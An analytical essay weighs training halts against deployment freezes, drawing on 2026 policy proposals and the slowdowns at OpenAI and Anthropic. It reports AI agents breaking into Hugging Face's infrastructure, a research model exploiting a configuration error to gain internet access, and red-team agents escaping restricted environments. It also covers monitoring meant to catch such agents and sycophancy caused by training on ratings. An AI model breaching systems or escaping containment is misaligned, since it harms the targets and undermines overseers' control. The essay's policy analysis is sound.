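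The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its own plan for an international slowdown, Plan A, in *AI 2040*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, names both Plan A and the treaty as possible templates for a deal with China. In Plan A, countries coordinate before any of them regulates AI seriously at home. The group later worked out what the United States could do by itself, and that work is specific about existing models.

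The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those used only inside companies. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their computing power to run models for outside customers. Any chips that customers didn't need would sit idle. Release would then stop training, because a chip that is running a model for a customer can't train one at the same time.

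Li Gan's work on computing power suggested that a deployment freeze would move chips from serving customers to research. Halting training while release continues would do the reverse. Gan's example company starts with 45% of its chips serving customers. If it had to use all of them that way, it could serve more than twice as many requests, so this kind of halt would probably make existing models cheaper and spread them faster. Institutions would learn more from using the models, and criminals would also get more use out of them.

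Taken literally, the rule would also stop a company from testing its own models, since tests use computing power and the company is not an outside customer. The public could keep using the models while the company stopped learning from its own tests, which is nearly the opposite of a deployment freeze. Outside researchers could still buy access, but they couldn't read a model's full reasoning or compare versions from different stages of training. The AI Futures Project would prefer to allow safety research, though it admits that a regulator would struggle to tell it from work that makes models more capable.

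Its second option deals with that problem by requiring publication. Companies would spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research, and could use the remaining 5% to make models more capable. They would have to publish the results and code of the safety research, with limited exceptions, so a company that used the 25% to improve its models would be paying for discoveries that its competitors got for free.

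The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would speed up capabilities about as much as another 5% of computing power would, making 10% in all. Gan's company spends 50% of its computing power on research, so it would have a fifth of what it had before. If research speed varies with the square root of computing power, which fits Gan's figures, research would continue at about 45% of its old speed. This rough estimate suggests that even a severe limit on computing would slow research without halting it.

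### Whether researchers need new models

An old objection to a training halt is that people learn how to make AI safe by building it. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, depends on testing ideas on capable models. In Belrose's view, researchers achieved little in the two decades before GPT-3, when they had no such models. A halt would keep researchers from studying the problems of newer systems, because they would have only older ones to work on.

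PauseAI acknowledges that a full pause without exceptions might produce too little progress on alignment, and that developers who cared about neither safety nor the pause might then build a dangerous system anyway. Its approval route is meant to let researchers learn from bigger systems whose safety they can assure. But researchers would often be training a bigger system to find out whether it is safe, and PauseAI concedes that a model's capabilities are hard to predict before training. A cautious regulator might therefore approve only the training runs from which researchers would learn least.

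Although he opposes a halt, Anthropic's chief executive gave a better answer to Belrose in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even one or two more years before models became critically capable.

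Some of the best support for this comes from OpenAI's study of its own models after the attack on Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a new test of how readily a model would break into infrastructure while attempting the same hacking tasks. Giving the model ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut that tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran its current monitoring system on the old records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI learned all this from models it had already trained.

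So Belrose's objection was much stronger in 2023 than it is now. It could become strong again during a long halt, because no new models would be trained and researchers will tend to find the easiest faults in the existing ones first. Suppose they find half of the remaining faults every six months. They would find 75% of the faults in the first year and only about 1% in the fourth. Real research is less regular, and a new method for reading a model's internal activity could reveal faults that earlier methods had missed. But researchers can't count on learning ten times as much from a ten-year halt as from a one-year halt.

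Researchers can also learn little from existing models about capabilities that nobody has built yet. They can't study skilled concealment, for example, in a model that is bad at concealing its aims. Developers can preview slightly stronger capabilities by giving a model more copies of itself, more tools or a much larger reasoning budget than customers can buy. Combining these methods produced the attack on Hugging Face, so it can evidently bring out behaviour that ordinary use doesn't. It is also dangerous, and a strict halt might forbid it, since PauseAI supports stopping improvements in how models run as well as in how developers train them.

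The value of a halt therefore depends on when it comes. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when AI systems are more capable, because each further increase in capability is then riskier and the systems can help with alignment research. It adds that time spent at lower capability levels is worth more if companies can't keep their models from being stolen or copied. A late halt gives researchers better models to study, but someone has to build those models first, and nobody knows in advance which will be the last one safe to study.

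People also disagree about how much time the research needs. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, doubts that the field is only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he concludes that such a slowdown probably requires an international agreement. Amodei's "year or two" is for greatly reducing the risk, a lower standard.

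### OpenAI's hold on its largest run

OpenAI came closest to halting training while releasing models in the late summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also still delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had given more evidence that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked.

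It is unclear how long that hold lasted. OpenAI did not answer when journalists asked when the slowdown had begun, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Based on OpenAI's statements, it lasted at least eight days, since the run was still on hold on 26 August. It could have lasted up to about ten weeks, if it began when staff traced the attack to their own agents on 20 July and ended when OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October.

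The October date comes from a second pause, so the upper figure is less likely. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that in September a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, so it must have been training some of them until then. The largest run may have been one of these, or it may have stayed on hold the whole time.

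OpenAI kept releasing models during these weeks. On 3 September it began selling GPT-6 Astra, first to selected cybersecurity and business customers, according to AFP's *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that a day later the model was reaching Business subscribers and people on the Pro plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month. Two smaller GPT-6 models followed later in the month. The public got OpenAI's strongest model so far only eight days after the company last confirmed that it was holding back its largest training run.

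This arrangement preserved almost every source of evidence. Customers used existing models and then Astra, while staff ran tests and smaller training runs. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, so the slowdown favoured learning in the laboratory over other research. The only evidence it delayed was about how a model trained at the larger scale would behave.

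The August hold also left some of the danger in place. The September escape happened after OpenAI had introduced stricter controls, and it involved a research model that the hold had evidently not stopped. OpenAI contained the incident, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before it resumed training.

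One of those flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not issue a new version until OpenAI told them about the problem. The exercise may have made millions of people a little safer, and it required neither a public release nor a new training run.

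Reuters reported that OpenAI resumed training after this internal exercise, and gave no indication that the company was waiting to hear from Astra's customers. If a company releases a model during a halt to learn whether training is safe, it should decide beforehand what it would need to see in the public's experience before restarting, so that the release informs that decision.

OpenAI reported that the slowdown required substantial engineering work and delayed frontier research. It estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. But customers saw little of this. GPT-6.2 Astra came almost 11 weeks after Astra, which had come eight weeks after GPT-5.6, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra probably explains much of the difference.

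### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic combined limits on training, release and internal use. It delayed pretraining until at least January to give itself time to improve alignment and make the next model's weights harder to steal. Nolan reported that the company might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

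Alongside the delay, Anthropic had paused general release until its misuse filters improved, and it adopted the 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

These measures affect different evidence.

| Measure | Evidence that still comes in | Evidence that comes late or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | Public use of existing models and of Astra; smaller training runs | How a model trained at that scale behaves |
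| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Public use of models on sale; tests and internal use of every finished model | Everything about the next model, by at least six weeks |
| Anthropic's pause on general release | Tests and internal use of new models; public use of older ones | What ordinary customers and criminals do with new models |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Tests of the new model; public use, if the company releases it | Two weeks' experience of the model as a tool for AI research |

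Only the pause on general release keeps a new model from the public, as a deployment freeze would. Anthropic may find it hard to judge when its filters are good enough to end the pause, because it needs to know how criminals would attack them while criminals have no access to the model.

The pause also works against one benefit of a waiting period. The AI Futures Project proposes a much longer wait, in which companies could use a model for AI research only nine months or more after they finished training it. The public would then probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it to build the next, so society would see what the model could do before it began to speed up AI development. If a company released a model every nine weeks, its researchers would be working with one about four releases old.

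A 14-day wait is too short. The public first got a Mythos-class model 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff did. A 14-day wait starting when staff got access would have ended 13 weeks before the public release, and even a 90-day wait would have ended about two weeks before it. General release is now paused for an unknown period, so Anthropic's researchers will almost certainly have the next frontier model first.

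The two-week wait may still help by giving testers more time to find the kind of behaviour that Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed, before the new model has any part in designing its successor. That benefit depends on what else staff may do with the model, since they can learn much more from using it for ordinary work under close monitoring than from tests alone.

### How much time the measures gain

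Lifland published forecasts of these delays the day after Anthropic's announcement, using the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI will come to automate AI research.

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
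| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

Lifland's estimate that a six-week delay gains less than three days assumes that Anthropic's other research continues, as Anthropic intends. While the big run is on hold, staff can develop better training methods, test them in small experiments and improve existing models. If their work reduced the computing needed for a given result by 2% a week, a 20-week run that started six weeks late would take about 17.7 weeks and finish less than four weeks late. The company's other routes to stronger AI, such as further post-training of older models, could make up much of the remaining time.

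A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again with each new model. Suppose each model lets a company do research twice as fast as the one before. During a 14-day wait, the company has to use the older model, so it does only as much research as the new model would allow in seven days, and loses the other seven. Over four models, it would lose 28 days. If each model made research only 10% faster, the company would lose little more than a day per model.

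This also explains why the AI Futures Project thinks such restrictions might appeal to people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development. If they are right, the rule burdens companies very little, but if AI does speed up its own development, the rule slows progress most when progress is fastest. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, in large part because of AI, which suggests that the effect would not be trivial.

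The forecasts depend on generous assumptions. For the longer waiting period, Lifland assumes the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Amodei proposed it only for models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make many small improvements without triggering it. The figures for the 14-day version depend on Anthropic continuing it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, but Anthropic has so far called it an experiment. Lifland describes the longer-wait figures as medians with high uncertainty, and thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

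Lifland also has a motive to estimate low, because he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible and a tiny figure for a voluntary delay supports the case for something stronger. But he called the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and welcomed the longer one, which suggests he wasn't only trying to belittle Anthropic's measures. The ranking of the measures is also more reliable than the numbers, because a wait that recurs with every model will usually gain more time than a single postponement while research continues, whatever the exact rate of progress.

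In the most favourable forecast, a 90-day wait might gain about five months before the automation of most white-collar work, well short of Amodei's year or two. The delay that Anthropic actually imposed on its next model gains days. Staff can use six weeks to improve security even if the delay doesn't postpone dangerous capabilities, but these measures don't give researchers much longer with current models.

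### Why stopping one run is not a training halt

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have halted training. Axios observed in August that both were slowing or staging some of their work, "but neither is stopping". Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting training. In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely.

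A real halt would have to cover much more than a company's largest training run. Developers make models more capable through pretraining, reinforcement learning, better data and better tools, and they can stop one of these while continuing the others. OpenAI's hold covered one planned run of reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's delay covered the pretraining of one model. Competitors were free to continue all four kinds of work.

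Even the AI Futures Project's rule that all computing must serve customers would leave gaps. Companies might stockpile training data before the rule took effect. Their staff could also keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, because that work depends on ideas as well as chips. An inspector could confirm that nobody was training a frontier model, but companies would still be in a better position when the halt ended than when it began.

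The small effect forecast for Anthropic's delay is an estimate for one company postponing one training run while its other research continues, so it is not evidence that training halts achieve nothing. OpenAI's experience cannot show what institutions would do with a year of unchanging models, because the company released a new model during the hold.

### How release speeds up training

Supporters of a freeze can object that release and training are hard to separate, because release pays for training, supplies data for it and gives competitors a reason to train more. If so, a policy that allows release will undermine any limit on training.

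In a training halt that allows sales, companies would keep earning from existing models, which would make the halt easier for them to accept and leave them with more to spend when it ends. Belrose, as quoted by PauseAI, pointed out that chip performance for a given price had been doubling every 2.5 years, which would make it 16 times higher after a decade. The gain over a single year would be only about 32%. But if a company also used its sales revenue to double the number of chips it owned, its first training run after a one-year halt could use about 2.6 times as much computing power as its last run before the halt.

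PauseAI's answer is to stop improvements in computing hardware too, and to continue the pause until people know how to build safe AI. Stopping hardware improvements would reduce the danger of a sudden jump, but it has a serious drawback because the same chips run existing models for customers. A regulator could instead raise the limit on training in steps. A freeze on releases would be an indirect way to get the same effect, and investors might pay for chips anyway. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% after it announced the training delay. This suggests that investors have some patience, but a single day's trading so soon after the company's stock market debut is weak evidence.

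Customers also supply data. Their conversations show developers where a model fails, and developers can train on both conversations and ratings. OpenAI's training on user ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from training on customer data or on AI-generated data bought from others. The second ban would stop a company from selling computing power to a partner and buying back the training data the partner generated with it. Enforcing these bans would require inspectors or well-protected whistleblowers inside the companies. A freeze has an advantage here, because a regulator could more easily check that a model had not gone on sale.

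Released models also help competitors, who can train their own models on the answers. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown in the United States to slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to distil from and less to steal. If American companies kept releasing finished models during a national halt, Chinese companies would slow down less. This argument applies only to models that are not yet public, since foreign developers can already learn from public ones.

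Rivalry between companies may matter most. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that when OpenAI released Astra, it told the public that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones. A claim like that puts pressure on Anthropic to respond with a stronger model. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", though he argues that a leading company can also pull others towards better safety practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because he believes that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence and that even its best safety practices are still far from adequate.

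These are good arguments against releasing models while training continues, but they are much weaker against releasing them during a binding halt. Companies couldn't respond to a competitor by training a stronger model, however much money and data they had, so they would have to compete on price, reliability and tools. In the extended version of Gans's model, a freeze was the better choice only if release added enough to the risk of training. During an enforced halt, release would add almost nothing to that risk until training resumed. If the halt is short, voluntary or full of exceptions, companies will use their sales to prepare for the next run, and the case for restricting release becomes stronger.

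A binding halt on training would not answer the objection that release exposes the public to misuse, because criminals would keep using existing models and get better at it. But defenders would also improve, and the models they defend against would stop getting stronger. Suppose a software company can repair 10 flaws a week, and every nine weeks a new AI model reveals 200 more that older models couldn't find. The company repairs 90 in that time and falls another 110 behind with each release. If no stronger models arrive, it can clear the most recent 200 in 20 weeks.

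The same company would be worse off if a developer finished a powerful hacking model just before the halt and then sold it to everyone. The flaws would take just as long to repair, but attackers could look for them from the first day. Releasing such a model only to defenders, or to everyone with its hacking skills blocked, would protect the public better than the training halt. Regulators could require either restriction for finished models with dangerous skills and let companies keep releasing the others.
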